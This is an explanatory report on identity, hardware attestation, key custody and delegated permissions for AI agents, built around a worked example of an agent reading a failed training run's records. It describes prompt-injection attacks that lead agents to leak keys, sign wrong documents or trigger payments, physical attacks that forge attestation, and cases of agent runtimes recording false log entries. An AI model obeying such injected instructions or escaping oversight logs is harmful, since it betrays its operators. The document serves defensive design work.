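Confidential-computing processors can attest to a particular program or virtual machine (software that behaves like a separate computer). They also encrypt its memory, so even the server's administrators should not be able to read it. Intel's SGX protects parts of programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. Some Nvidia GPUs, the chips that run many large models, have a similar mode. Intel (2026) describes a service that checks a protected virtual machine and Nvidia H100 or B200 GPUs in one procedure.

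Attestation involves three roles. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier judges the evidence, and the relying party acts on the verdict. In the example, the attester is the protected virtual machine that contains instance 4,172's runtime. The developer's security team runs the verifier, and the activation gateway is the relying party. The exchange could work like this:

1. The gateway sends the runtime a 256-bit challenge.
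2. The runtime creates a key pair in protected memory and computes r = H(challenge ‖ public key ‖ 4172).
3. The processor produces a report that contains r, the version of its firmware and a measurement M, which is a hash of the software that the virtual machine started with. It signs the report with a key whose certificate leads back to the manufacturer.
4. The runtime sends the report, the challenge and the public key to the verifier.
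5. The verifier checks the signature and certificates, looks for M in a list of approved builds, rejects outdated firmware and recomputes r.
6. The verifier signs a verdict stating that this public key belongs to an approved runtime, which assigned it to instance 4,172. The verdict includes the challenge and expires after ten minutes.
7. The gateway checks the verdict and the challenge. The runtime can now sign its access request with the new key.

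If r did not include the public key, an attacker could obtain a genuine report from an honest machine and present it with a different key. The instance number is weaker evidence, because the processor cannot distinguish between sessions and signs whatever value the runtime supplies. The gateway can rely on the number only because M matches a build that the developer trusts to number its sessions correctly.

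Someone also has to decide which builds to approve. Every update to the runtime produces a new M, and an M that nobody can connect to reviewed source code proves little. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by a developer at Ritual, a company that uses confidential computing, describes this problem with Google's cloud. Google publishes and signs the firmware for its protected virtual machines, so customers can check that they received the intended file. The source code is not public, so they cannot easily check what the firmware does.

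The measurement M also doesn't reflect the contents of the system prompt if the runtime loads the prompt after the virtual machine starts. Weights on a separate GPU server need their own evidence. To cover all five layers in one verdict, a developer has to measure each layer and bind the results to the same challenge and key.

### Identities issued by software

Many organizations already give programs identities without a separate chip for each one. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for this, and *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes it as the recommended choice for AI agents in companies. Typically, a local service uses the operating system or container platform to identify the calling program, checks the result against registered rules, and issues a short-lived certificate containing the program's name.

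The program doesn't need a password to obtain its first certificate, so an attacker has one less secret to steal. However, several copies of a program often share one name. A developer could register a separate name for each AI instance, but the local service would still identify the process rather than the conversation inside it. Ramil and colleagues add that SPIFFE identifies the server or container and does not show which weights are running.

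An identifier can also come directly from a key. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) uses the SHA-256 hash of an agent's public key as the agent's identifier. Nobody has to assign this identifier, and using it requires the matching private key. A certificate from the agent's organization then adds the organization's name and the agent's role. Because the identifier depends only on the key, a copied agent with a copied key has the same identifier as the original, and an agent that replaces its key looks like a new agent to the system.

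| Identifier | What it names | Who vouches for it | What happens to a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE name | A program in a known environment | The company's identity service | It gets its own certificate, often with the same name |
| Hash of a public key | A key pair | Nobody, until an authority certifies it | It keeps the identifier if it has the key |
| ID proposed by Chan and colleagues | One session | The company that runs the model | It gets a new, linked ID if the company notices |

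It would make sense for an activation gateway to use SPIFFE to identify the runtime, and to have the runtime give each session its own key and a name that records where the session came from.

Nguyen and Husain tested their design in a simulation of eight organizations, each with five agents. The attack tests used two of the organizations and covered 14 kinds of attack, each with five wordings, five language models and three repetitions. A panel of five models judged whether the system had stopped each attack. The system stopped 43% of attacks with no defence, mostly because the models refused, and 84% with all the blocking checks on. For the 11 attacks they ran in every configuration, the rate rose from 40% to 80%. Ordinary tasks succeeded about as often as before.

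| Attack in the simulation | Stopped before the relevant check | Stopped after it |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no credentials | 20% | 100% |
| Stolen or forged certificate | 56% | 100% |
| Someone swaps the model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone changes the system prompt | 27% | 100% |

The model swap shows why a gateway might need evidence about the weights. The substitute model did the work, so its answers did not reveal the swap. The perfect scores are unsurprising, because a check that compares the running model with the approved one will always find a difference if it receives accurate information, as it did here. The whole federation ran in one process and had no hardware root of trust, so the simulation did not test a compromised machine that misreports its model. The researchers also did not measure what happens when someone presents a certificate without its key.

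The results have other limits. Four of the five judges were also among the models under test, although the judges agreed on 96% of their votes. Some models returned empty replies that the scoring may have counted. Results for attacks that no check targeted still shifted by 10 to 25 percentage points between configurations, so only the large gains are meaningful. The checks took about 174 microseconds per request, which suggests that speed is not an obstacle, although this figure excludes the time needed for hardware attestation.

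### What a valid attestation leaves open

None of this shows what a model will do with the text it reads. In the same simulation, the system stopped 51% of prompt injections without any checks and 52% with all of them. An agent that follows a malicious instruction in run 311's error log still has the approved weights, prompt and runtime, so its attestation report is still correct.

Attestation can also go out of date. The measurement usually describes what the machine loaded, so an attacker who later exploits a flaw in the runtime can take control without changing the measurement. Attesting more often doesn't fix this if each attestation repeats the original measurement. A short session gives the intruder less time before the gateway repeats its other checks.

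The relying party also depends on the hardware maker, because every report relies on the maker's root key and firmware. In a joint security review with Microsoft, Intel found flaws in TDX that let an attacker forge attestation data or take over the software module that enforces the protection. Researchers later found a flaw in AMD processors, named Fabricked. Tom's Hardware reported that a malicious cloud operator could use it to read and alter the memory of protected virtual machines and forge their attestation reports without physical access. The researchers reported a 100% success rate. Makers can often repair such flaws with new firmware, so a verifier should reject old versions.

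### The physical attacks of 2025

Firmware updates are less useful against someone with physical access to the server. In autumn 2025, two groups of researchers announced attacks that attach a device to a server's memory.

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. Their device cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, and extracted sensitive information from protected servers. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it worked against both Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on systems with DDR4 memory, an older type that many servers still use. Intel said that an attacker could use the method to read and write memory protected by SGX and to attack attestation keys.

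*TEE.fail* extended such attacks to DDR5, the newer memory type. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) put the cost of their equipment at under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000. They extracted keys from Intel machines that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, and could use these keys to sign false reports about any software. They also took signing keys from a protected virtual machine on a recent AMD processor.

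Nvidia's GPU attestation failed as a result. With a forged processor report, the researchers could present a GPU attestation from another computer as their own and run AI workloads without protection. A gateway that relied on the combined evidence would have accepted a machine the attacker chose.

Intel and AMD both replied that their products do not promise to prevent physical attacks of this kind. Intel recommended a memory integrity mode on newer processors as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which redirect memory addresses. Intel kept the same position in a brief security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), and Chuang and colleagues say Intel told them that an update cannot fix the memory encryption in current chips. AMD said in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that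 it planned no fixes for either attack.

Later remedies mostly try to establish who has physical control of a processor. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users accept only machines in verified locations, or only processors on a list. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes a protocol that adds the data-centre operator as another root of trust alongside the chip maker. Intel has designed a similar mechanism, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a specific processor. The Ritual developer considered Intel's mechanism the most important upcoming development but wrote that its tools had not yet shipped.

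These remedies are needed because, according to the same post, anyone can run Google's published firmware on a suitable machine at home and produce an Intel report that looks exactly like one from Google's data centre. The report proves that the processor and firmware are genuine, but not that the machine is physically guarded.

How much this weakness matters for an activation gateway depends on who relies on the attestation. A thief attacking a developer over the internet cannot attach a device to a machine's memory, so attestation still makes it harder to impersonate an approved machine. A dishonest technician in the data centre might be able to attach one. The problem is greatest for outside evaluators who want proof of which model a developer is running, because the developer owns the hardware and could in principle forge the evidence. These evaluators would need an independent party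 to control the machines or at least inspect them.

### Permanent identifiers and anonymous attestation

An identifier that never changes lets different services link everything its holder does. Chan and colleagues warn that outsiders could track an AI instance much as cookies track people across websites, and that an instance's history could reveal its user's identity or preferences. Governments might also force a company to disclose who was behind an instance. Drake's registry would deliberately make the links permanent so that an agent keeps its reputation. Good behaviour, mistakes and false accusations would then all affect that reputation for years.

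The designers of the TPM faced the same objection, since a chip that showed its endorsement key everywhere would make its owner easy to track. One answer was to use a new attestation key for each service, but the company that certifies these keys can still link them. Direct anonymous attestation prevents this. The device obtains a credential for a secret number f without revealing f to the issuer. It can later prove mathematically that it holds a valid credential without showing which one.

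A service may still want to recognise a returning device, for example to limit how often it connects. The device can compute a pseudonym for each service:

N = B^f mod p

The device's pseudonym is the remainder when Bᶠ is divided by p, where B is a number derived from the service's name, f is the device's secret number and p is a large prime. For example, if p = 23 and f = 7, a service with B = 2 receives 13, the remainder when 2⁷ = 128 is divided by 23. A service with B = 3 receives 2, the remainder from 3⁷ = 2,187. Each service receives the same pseudonym on every visit, but with numbers of realistic size, the two services have no practical way to tell that 13 and 2 belong to the same device. If someone publishes a stolen f, every service can compute the matching pseudonym and block it.

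The anonymity becomes a problem when a secret leaks without anyone knowing. A thief could use one stolen f to make many fake devices look genuine, and the services would have trouble tracing them to a common source. The proposed remedies for TEE.fail increase this conflict between anonymity and security, because a verifier that accepts only certain processors must be able to tell which processor it is dealing with.

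Anonymity is harder to justify inside one company, because the log has to show which instance read run 311 and who authorized it. A new key for each session would probably protect privacy well enough. The developer could keep its own restricted record of which session and engineer each key belongs to, while an outside service that the agent contacts would see only a key that expires when the task ends.

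## How can an AI agent use a key that it cannot read?

An AI agent can use a key without reading it if a separate program holds the key and the agent only sends requests to that program. Several companies already protect API keys and access tokens this way. Researchers have also built a prototype in which an agent requests signatures from a security chip. A broader design, which would give every agent its own hardware-held keys, has been proposed but not built. These methods make it much harder for an agent to leak a key, but hostile text can still trick the agent into requesting a harmful use of it.

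### How a secret spreads

A language model can repeat anything in its context window. If a developer puts an API key in the system prompt so that an agent can call a service, text that the agent reads later may lead it to print the key. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) traces what happens after someone pastes a key into a chat. The surrounding software may copy the key into the conversation history, logs, long-term memory, generated code and error messages before the agent has called any service. Deleting the original message does not remove these copies. An AI developer's internal logs would then contain working keys, and anyone allowed to read a transcript could use the keys in it.

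Moving the key to a file or an environment variable (a setting that a program receives when it starts) keeps it out of the prompt, but an agent that can run commands can usually read either. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) found that many frameworks still guide developers to store keys in unencrypted environment variables.

Anthropic's first design for Managed Agents, a service that runs long tasks for customers, had a similar weakness. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, code written by Claude ran in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker could have obtained them just by using a prompt injection to get Claude to read its own environment. The attacker could then have started new sessions without the original restrictions.

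### Adding the secret outside the agent's reach

Anthropic fixed this by moving the tokens out of the container. When Claude calls a customer's tool, the call goes to a proxy, a program that forwards requests. The proxy receives a token tied to the session, fetches the real credential from a vault and calls the outside service. For code repositories, the setup process configures the connection in advance, so Claude can upload and download code without handling the token.

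Other companies give the agent a placeholder. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) describes a computer environment that OpenAI provides for its models. InfoQ (2026) reported that the model sees only placeholders in this environment, and a layer outside the container replaces them with the real credentials. Docker's *Credentials* describes a proxy that replaces a placeholder only in traffic to one chosen domain. If hostile text persuades the agent to send the placeholder to a different website, that site receives a useless string. However, the proxy replaces the placeholder wherever it appears in a request to the chosen domain. If that domain lets users post public comments, an agent might be able to publish the real key by writing the placeholder in a comment.

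Kenney and colleagues tested a vault of this kind made by their own company, Corvic AI. They ran 16 checks from inside the environment where an agent's code runs, and all had the expected result. A request to GitHub succeeded with the right identity, although the researchers found no key in the environment variables, the usual credential files or the request as the agent's code prepared it. They also contacted three websites that send back whatever they receive, and none of the replies contained the key. The test was small and did not cover redirects or a destination that an attacker had taken over.

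A second connection in the same test failed because the vault put the key in a header, while the service required it in the web address. No secret leaked, but the agent could not do its work. Developers who run into such failures may be tempted to paste in the key by hand.

A proxy can also limit what a hijacked agent does. In the healthcare system described in *Caging the Agents* (2026), an attacker who takes over an agent reaches the proxy but not the keys, and the proxy restricts the destination, number and size of requests.

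The hidden secret is still a bearer credential in all these systems. The proxy sends it to the service, and anyone who steals it from the proxy's memory or the service's logs can use it elsewhere. A signer avoids this because it releases only signatures.

### The Agent Authenticator

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a signer, modelled on passkeys, for AI agents. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, who has not built a full implementation or measured its performance. Its security analysis is informal, so a mathematical analysis or a working version might reveal flaws in the design.

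The authenticator is a background program that runs separately from the agent and keeps its keys in secure hardware. The design treats the model and every program it starts as untrusted. It uses four kinds of key:

| Key | Where it is | What it is for | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver key | The engineer's passkey device | Approving mandates and risky actions | Long-term |
| Authenticator identity key | The authenticator's hardware | Identifying the authenticator | The life of the device or cloud environment |
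| Agent credential key | The authenticator's hardware, one for each agent and service | Signing access requests | One task in the cloud; on a local machine, until the mandate expires or someone revokes the key |
| Evidence key | The authenticator's hardware | Signing records of each decision | Until the next scheduled replacement |

When the agent makes a request, the runtime reads the destination from its live encrypted connection and passes it to the authenticator. The model can request an action but cannot choose the address that the authenticator signs. If hostile text sends the agent to a fake activation gateway, the authenticator has no key for that address and does not sign. An intruder who controls the runtime could defeat this protection by reporting a false destination.

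Services also need to judge how well a key is protected, and every hardware maker has its own format for attestation reports. Ganesan reduces these reports to four assurance levels:

- **AL0:** Ordinary software holds the keys.
- **AL1:** The operating system's key store holds them without hardware isolation, or the only evidence is an identity issued by a cloud provider.
- **AL2:** Dedicated security hardware, such as a TPM, holds the keys, but nothing isolates the other software on the machine.
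- **AL3:** A protected processor environment holds the keys, isolates the agent's code and measures the runtime.

An activation gateway could, for example, accept AL2 for reading records and require AL3 for changing the logging settings. But one scale cannot express every risk. TEE.fail demonstrates how to forge reports from the kind of protected environment that qualifies for AL3, so AL3 would not necessarily be safer than AL2 against a technician with physical access.

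### What the authenticator signs

The authenticator signs a structure called AgentData. Instance 4,172's request for the records of failed run 311 might contain these values:

| Field | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Service and address | Activation gateway A and its web address, both supplied by the runtime |
| Challenge | A fresh random value from the gateway |
| Credential | The identifier of instance 4,172's key for this gateway |
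| Mandate | A hash of the permission that engineer 86 signed |
| Assurance level | AL2 |
| Counter | 58 |
| Action | Read activation records of run 311, 02:00 to 08:00 |
| Within the mandate? | Yes |
| Human approved this action? | No |

A mandate can require fresh approval for some actions. For those actions, the engineer receives a summary of the action and approves it with a passkey, which signs a hash of the AgentData. The approval is valid only for that request.

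The gateway then makes its checks in this order:

1. The credential exists and nobody has revoked it.
2. The service name and address are the gateway's own.
3. The challenge is fresh and unused.
4. The signature is valid.
5. The counter is higher than the last one received.
6. The mandate's hash matches the registered mandate, which has not expired.
7. The mandate permits the action.
8. The assurance level satisfies the mandate and the gateway's own rules.
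9. The message includes a valid human approval, if the action needs one.

If every check succeeds, the gateway issues a short-lived access token that works only with the agent's key, using DPoP.

The counter can reveal a copied key. Suppose a thief copies a software-held key just after the real authenticator has used counter 57. The real authenticator signs its next request with 58. If the thief also uses 58, the gateway receives the same number twice and revokes the key. If the thief instead jumps ahead to 1,000, the real authenticator's next request, with 59, is too low and also triggers revocation.

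Like the random values that can reveal a copied runtime, the counter works only while both copies are in use. It can raise a false alarm if an honest agent sends two requests at nearly the same time and the second arrives first. The counter also belongs to the key rather than the agent, so if an operator copies instance 4,172 and both copies use the same authenticator, the counter rises normally and the gateway does not detect the copy.

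The order of the checks also stops an outsider from getting the key revoked by sending a forged or old message. The gateway rejects a forged message with a low counter at the signature check, before it checks the counter. It rejects an old, genuine message even earlier because the message's challenge has already been used.

### The request for a second run

Suppose the engineer's mandate lets instance 4,172 read six hours of run 311's activation records until 18:00. The authenticator checks the agent's first request against the mandate and signs the request. The gateway then opens the records.

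The agent finds that values in one layer grew abnormally before the failure. It suspects that run 298, which used the same machines a week earlier, had the same fault, so it asks for that run's records too. The mandate covers only run 311, so the authenticator refuses to sign, without having to evaluate the agent's theory. If a software error made the authenticator sign anyway, the gateway would find the mismatch when it compared the action with the mandate.

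The agent can report its theory to the engineer, who may approve a second mandate for run 298. An old API key from a configuration file would not help the agent unless the developer had, for convenience, kept a route that accepts bearer credentials.

### A working prototype

Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, built a signer for documents and code changes at a Huawei laboratory in Helsinki. A request passes through five layers:

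1. **Registration:** The operator registers the agent, its identity key and the tools it may use.
2. **Session:** A short-lived encrypted session records the user's exact request, an expiry time and the number of signatures allowed.
3. **Fixed rules:** Software checks the tool, the number of signatures used and the content to be signed. It also marks sessions in which the agent has fetched outside material.
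4. **Judgement:** A second language model compares the planned action with the user's request. Doubtful requests, and those without a document chosen in advance, go to a person.
5. **Hardware:** The key store signs and returns only the signature.

The third layer provides most of the protection. When the operator already knows which document the agent should sign, the operator registers the document's hash before the agent reads anything. If hostile text later persuades the agent to submit a different document, the hashes do not match and the software rejects it in under a millisecond. The agent has no tool for changing the registered hash.

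The researchers mainly used SoftHSM, a program that imitates a hardware security module, and confirmed that the same code worked with a physical TPM. They ran 12 attack scenarios four times on each of three models, hiding instructions in files that the agent read.

| Goal of the hidden instruction | Trials | Success without the protections | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a different document | 72 | 22.2% | 0% |
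| Sign another document before starting the task | 36 | 5.6% | 0% |
| Reveal the private key | 36 | 22.2% | 0% |
| All attacks | 144 | 18.1% | 0% |

In the signing attacks, the key was in the key store in both conditions. The attacks succeeded when the researchers switched off the other layers, which shows that hiding a key does not prevent its misuse. In the key-theft comparison, the unprotected agent could open an ordinary key file, which the protected system did not have.

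With 144 trials, the true success rate against the protected system could still be as high as 2.6%, at 95% confidence. The 18.1% figure is not an estimate for typical agents. The researchers told the models to follow all instructions, and they excluded a fourth model from the total because it fell for only one of 48 attacks. With the protections on, the models completed all 10 legitimate tasks they attempted.

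The system is weaker when nobody can choose the document in advance. In another test, the user asked the agent to process an inbox and sign whatever needed signing, while attackers hid instructions in the descriptions of its tools. These attacks succeeded in 86.7% of trials on one model and in every trial on another. None succeeded when the system sent each request to a person.

But nobody reviewed those requests, so they timed out and the system blocked them. In the test of legitimate inbox tasks, the test software approved requests automatically. The experiments therefore show that risky requests would reach a person, but they provide no evidence that the person could tell a bad request from a good one.

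The judging model also failed when the attackers gave their file a name similar to the one the user had requested. When the user had asked for "contract.txt", the model blocked every attempt to sign "appendix_b.txt" but none of the 60 attempts to sign "contract_v2_final_approved.txt". Sambrook and Sovio conclude that the judge can reduce the number of interruptions but that security should never depend on it.

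Speed could be a problem for a large AI developer. Each signature took about 10 milliseconds in software and about 350 with the TPM. The judge added about a second. When 20 agents shared the TPM, 67 of 100 signing requests failed because the five-minute sessions expired while the agents waited. The activation gateway would need faster hardware if thousands of agents used it, especially with DPoP, which requires a new signature for every web request.

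The prototype also shows how easily someone could bypass such checks by accident. If ordinary programs on the agent's machine can use the same key directly, the agent can get a signature by running one of them, without passing through the first four layers. Sambrook and Sovio recommend separate keys for agents and for people's own tools.

### The confused deputy

An agent that misuses a signer in this way is a "confused deputy", a program that someone tricks into using its authority for the wrong purpose. Norm Hardy gave the standard example in 1988. A compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, and users could name a file for its debugging output. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user who had no permission to change the billing file named it as the output file, and the compiler overwrote it.

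This differs from credential theft because the attacker never obtains the key. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) summarizes the agent version: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

Agents make the old problem harder because a language model's choice depends on everything in its context, whereas Hardy's compiler followed fixed rules that a programmer could correct. The attack can also arrive inside an ordinary document. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarize invoices from an inbox that contains a hostile email requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finances, without mentioning that its own task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and cannot detect that the request began with the email.

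David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models are "inherently confusable" because they do not separate instructions from data. He thinks developers may never fully prevent prompt injection and recommends using fixed controls outside the model to limit what it can do.

### Narrower permissions

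A narrow mandate is one such limit, but many agent toolkits do not check individual requests by default. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let developers restrict which tools an agent can use, but by default none blocks a call whose values are unauthorized, such as a payment to an attacker's account.

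Mellafe Zuvic built a check that compares these values with rules written by the operator. It blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it and all 29 unauthorized requests from an attacking model that could see why its earlier attempts had failed. It also allowed all 10 legitimate requests in the test. An earlier version accepted a payment amount that was not a number because a comparison with the spending limit did not catch it, so even a fixed rule needs testing. The rule also has to come from outside the model, since an injection that changes the request could otherwise change the rule too.

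An agent can still do harm within a narrow mandate. A hidden instruction in run 311's error log might tell the agent to copy the activation records, which the engineer has approved it to read, to an outside address. If the upload needs no credential, the authenticator never receives a request it could refuse, so the developer has to block unapproved destinations at the network level. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that also replaces placeholders with real secrets, warns in its documentation that this replacement does not protect other private information in the agent's context.

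### Approving each action

A person who is asked to approve the exact action can catch some requests that a broad mandate would allow. Ganesan's design requires this approval only for actions listed in the mandate, because people who receive too many prompts may approve them without reading. No user study has tested whether engineers would read these prompts carefully.

Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, also found in tests of one coding tool that an approved command could have effects the user had not approved, even with no attacker involved. Reading a fixed set of records is easier to describe accurately than running a program, so exact approval would probably work better for activation records than for a maintenance interface that accepts arbitrary commands.

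### Checking which program is asking

Malicious software on the same machine might request a signature directly from the authenticator. To prevent this, Ganesan's authenticator signs only for programs it launched and programs started by those programs. But most desktop operating systems cannot prove which program made a request, and an intruder with administrator rights can defeat the check. Ganesan suggests running each agent in its own small virtual machine, which would make the programs easier to tell apart.

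Better isolation does not help against prompt injection. For this case, David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's level, a rule he takes from an online discussion between two developers. Under a strict version of the rule, instance 4,172 would lose access to the activation records as soon as it opened an error log that included text from the public internet.

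The developer could instead divide the work between two agents. The first would read the error log and report only the time of the failure and the number of the affected machine, in a fixed format. The second, which never sees the log, would use those values to request the records. Hostile text in the log could still make the first agent report the wrong time, but it could not pass an instruction to the second. However, the second agent would miss any useful clue in the log that does not fit the format.

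## How does a proven identity become permission, and how is its use recorded?

A valid signature establishes which agent is asking, but it should not grant access by itself, because an agent with good reason to read one run's records may have none to read another's. The gateway therefore has to decide each request separately and record the decision where neither the agent nor the engineer can edit it. Companies already use short-lived permissions and tamper-evident logs for ordinary software, but the versions for chains of AI agents are mostly research designs.

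### The parts of a decision

The gateway needs six facts about instance 4,172's request: the requester (the instance itself), its human sponsor (engineer 86), the purpose (finding out why run 311 failed), the exact records (activations from 02:00 to 08:00), the operation (reading) and the time when permission ends (18:00).

The sponsor matters because the agent should not be able to do anything that the engineer cannot. The gateway can compute the permission as an overlap:

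permission = E ∩ M ∩ A

E is the set of actions the engineer may take, M is the set listed in the mandate, and A is the set company policy allows agents to take. Suppose the engineer may read and delete activation records, while the mandate lists reading and copying. The agent may only read them, because the mandate doesn't list deleting and the engineer can't delegate a right to copy that they don't have. The gateway should look up E at the time of the request, since the engineer may have changed teams after signing the mandate.

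Some agents have more than one sponsor. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) describes an agent that serves a chat channel of twelve people with different permissions, and notes that current frameworks cannot represent this. The cautious rule is to allow the agent to do only what all twelve people may do, but that could leave it unable to do its job.

The purpose is the hardest field for software to check, because a requester can write anything in it. The gateway could require the number of an incident report that the monitoring system opened when run 311 failed. This would stop an agent from inventing an incident, though it would not prove that the agent needs activation records.

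*DelegateGuard*, a 2026 proposal for controlling agents' permissions, also specifies where data may go. The engineer could use it to restrict the results to an internal report, but the developer would still have to enforce that limit on the agent's outgoing traffic.

Traditional access tokens cannot express most of this because they typically contain broad labels such as "read logs". NIST names a newer standard, Rich Authorization Requests, that lets a program ask for a detailed permission, such as reading six hours of logs from one run.

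### Access that ends with the task

Under "zero standing privilege", an agent has no lasting permissions. It receives permission for one service and one operation when needed, and that permission expires unless the gateway evaluates the request again. The OpenID Foundation recommends lifetimes of minutes for most agent operations. Its members have seen companies store agents' access tokens that were valid for four months, long enough to make a temporary permission almost as risky as a permanent key.

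Short-lived permissions need frequent renewal, which depends on the authorization service, so engineers need a separate emergency route for when that service fails. Expiry can also be too slow if an agent starts to misbehave, so the developer needs a way to cancel one agent's permissions immediately without locking out the engineer or the engineer's other agents. Neither expiry nor cancellation recovers records that the agent has already copied.

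Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous in combination. An agent that may read activation records and may post to a public website can leak the records without exceeding either permission. *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes that established delegation standards do not restrict such combinations or account for what an agent has already done. A gateway could withdraw the right to post as soon as the agent opens the records.

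### Passing part of a task to another agent

Instance 4,172 may want help from a second agent, instance 4,190, to examine one layer of the network. It could share its own key, but then the log could not distinguish the two agents. A better method is to issue a smaller permission to the second agent's own key:

| Part of the permission | From engineer 86 to instance 4,172 | From instance 4,172 to instance 4,190 |
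|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Diagnose the failure of run 311 | Check one layer for abnormal values |
| Records | All layers, 02:00 to 08:00 | Layer 40, 07:00 to 08:00 |
| Operations | Read, delegate | Read |
| Destinations | Engineer's report, agents on this task | Agents on this task |
| Further delegation | One step | None |
| Expiry | 18:00 | 15:00 |

*DelegateGuard* states the rule formally. If p is the parent permission and c the child, the system issues c only if

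- labels(c) ⊆ labels(p)
- operations(c) ⊆ operations(p)
- destinations(c) ⊆ destinations(p)
- purpose(c) ≼ purpose(p)
- depth(c) < depth(p)

Labels are categories of data, ⊆ means "is contained in", and ≼ means "is the same as or a part of". Depth is the number of further delegations allowed, so every chain ends. Ganesan applies a similar rule to mandates and adds that a child mandate may not outlast its parent or accept a weaker assurance level.

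A computer can easily compare two lists of operations, but it can compare purposes only if someone has already recorded how they relate, for example that checking a layer is part of diagnosing a run. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, designers don't yet know how to describe a task precisely enough for software while keeping the description understandable to people. The survey also cautions that narrowing permissions at each step is an intuition shared by a few early sources rather than a consensus.

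The gateway must check the whole chain. *AgentCap* (2026), another proposed system, starts with the last agent and works back to the authority that issued the first permission. At each step it checks the signature, whether the permission narrowed, and whether anyone has revoked it. Suppose the engineer cancels instance 4,172's mandate at 14:20. Instance 4,190 still has a correctly signed permission that runs until 15:00, but the gateway refuses its next request because an earlier link is no longer valid. The system never reuses an earlier result, so the gateway always needs current revocation data.

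OAuth token exchange, an existing standard for acting on someone's behalf, can list each party in a delegation chain, but *Bounded Agents* points out that it does not compute a smaller permission at each step. A log could therefore show exactly how an agent received far more access than it needed. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying chains with several steps.

An agent's permission may also need to shrink while it works. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) distinguishes everything an agent's grant allows from what the agent may use at a given moment. A gateway could therefore suspend instance 4,172's access after the instance opens an untrusted error log, and restore it once someone has checked the log, without revoking the instance's key. Instance 4,190 might need the same restriction, since it takes instructions from an agent that may have read hostile text.

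### Four requests under one policy

The table below is an illustration, not the policy of any AI developer. It uses Ganesan's assurance levels, which run from AL0 (keys in ordinary software) to AL3 (keys and agent code inside a protected processor environment).

| Request | Identity evidence | Approval | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a redacted transcript of run 311 | AL1, with a key for this session | The engineer's mandate for the task | One hour |
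| Read raw activation records of run 311 | AL2, with a key for this session | The engineer approves the exact run and hours | Ten minutes, renewable until 18:00 |
| Attach a tool to a live model | AL3, plus proof of which tool | The model's operator; a second person if the tool can write | Fifteen minutes, then automatic removal |
| Change what the company logs | AL3 for the service that makes the change | Two people, neither of them the requester | One change, which reverts after an hour unless both renew it |

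A redacted transcript can have the weakest protection because software has already removed names and access keys from it, although it sometimes misses one. No comparable method removes a customer's name from raw activations, because information from one word spreads across many numbers. The policy therefore limits how many hours the agent can read.

A tool attached to a live model could expose the work of people who have nothing to do with run 311. The identity evidence has to cover the tool itself, because approval for a memory viewer should not also allow a program that can steer the model. The developer should enforce read-only access outside the tool so that a fault in the tool cannot change it.

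The agent may propose a change to the logging settings, for example because it needs more frequent measurements, but it is never permitted to make the change itself. A separate service applies the change after two people approve it. That service also records the old setting, the new setting and the names of both approvers in a log that the change cannot affect.

### Why an agent should not manage its own records

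Accountants call this arrangement separation of duties. The employee who pays invoices does not audit the payments, because they could hide a theft or overlook their own mistake. The same reasoning applies to an AI instance and the runtime that launches it.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a small experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries into a log that an agent's runtime kept about itself. A hash chain, which reveals later edits, detected none of them, while a log kept outside the runtime detected all 28. This is to be expected, because a hash chain protects whatever the runtime writes, including false entries.

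The gateway and the storage service should therefore write the access log for instance 4,172. The agent may send a note explaining why it opened the records, as long as the log labels the note as the agent's own account. The agent should not be able to delete entries, shorten the retention period or silence an alert. Another instance of the same model would probably not be independent enough to hold those powers, since both may have the same faults.

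### One approver or two

One engineer's approval is usually enough when the main danger is that an agent has misunderstood its task, because the engineer knows what the task requires and can refuse a request for the wrong run. But it doesn't help if the engineer is dishonest or an intruder controls the engineer's computer and passkey.

Defeating two-person approval requires two such failures at once. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) includes this as group delegation, in which a permission is valid only if n of m people authorize it. A two-of-five rule lets work continue when three approvers are unavailable. Each approver signs a hash of the same request, and the gateway checks that the signatures belong to different people, because otherwise one engineer with two passkeys could approve alone.

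The second approver adds less protection against carelessness. If each of two people independently catches a bad request with probability p, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − (1 − p)². This raises the chance from 50% to 75% when p = 0.5, but only from 13.6% to about 25% when p = 0.136. The improvement may be smaller if the second person assumes that the first has checked the request. Hiding the first person's decision until the second has decided would reduce this effect.

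### Why people click "allow"

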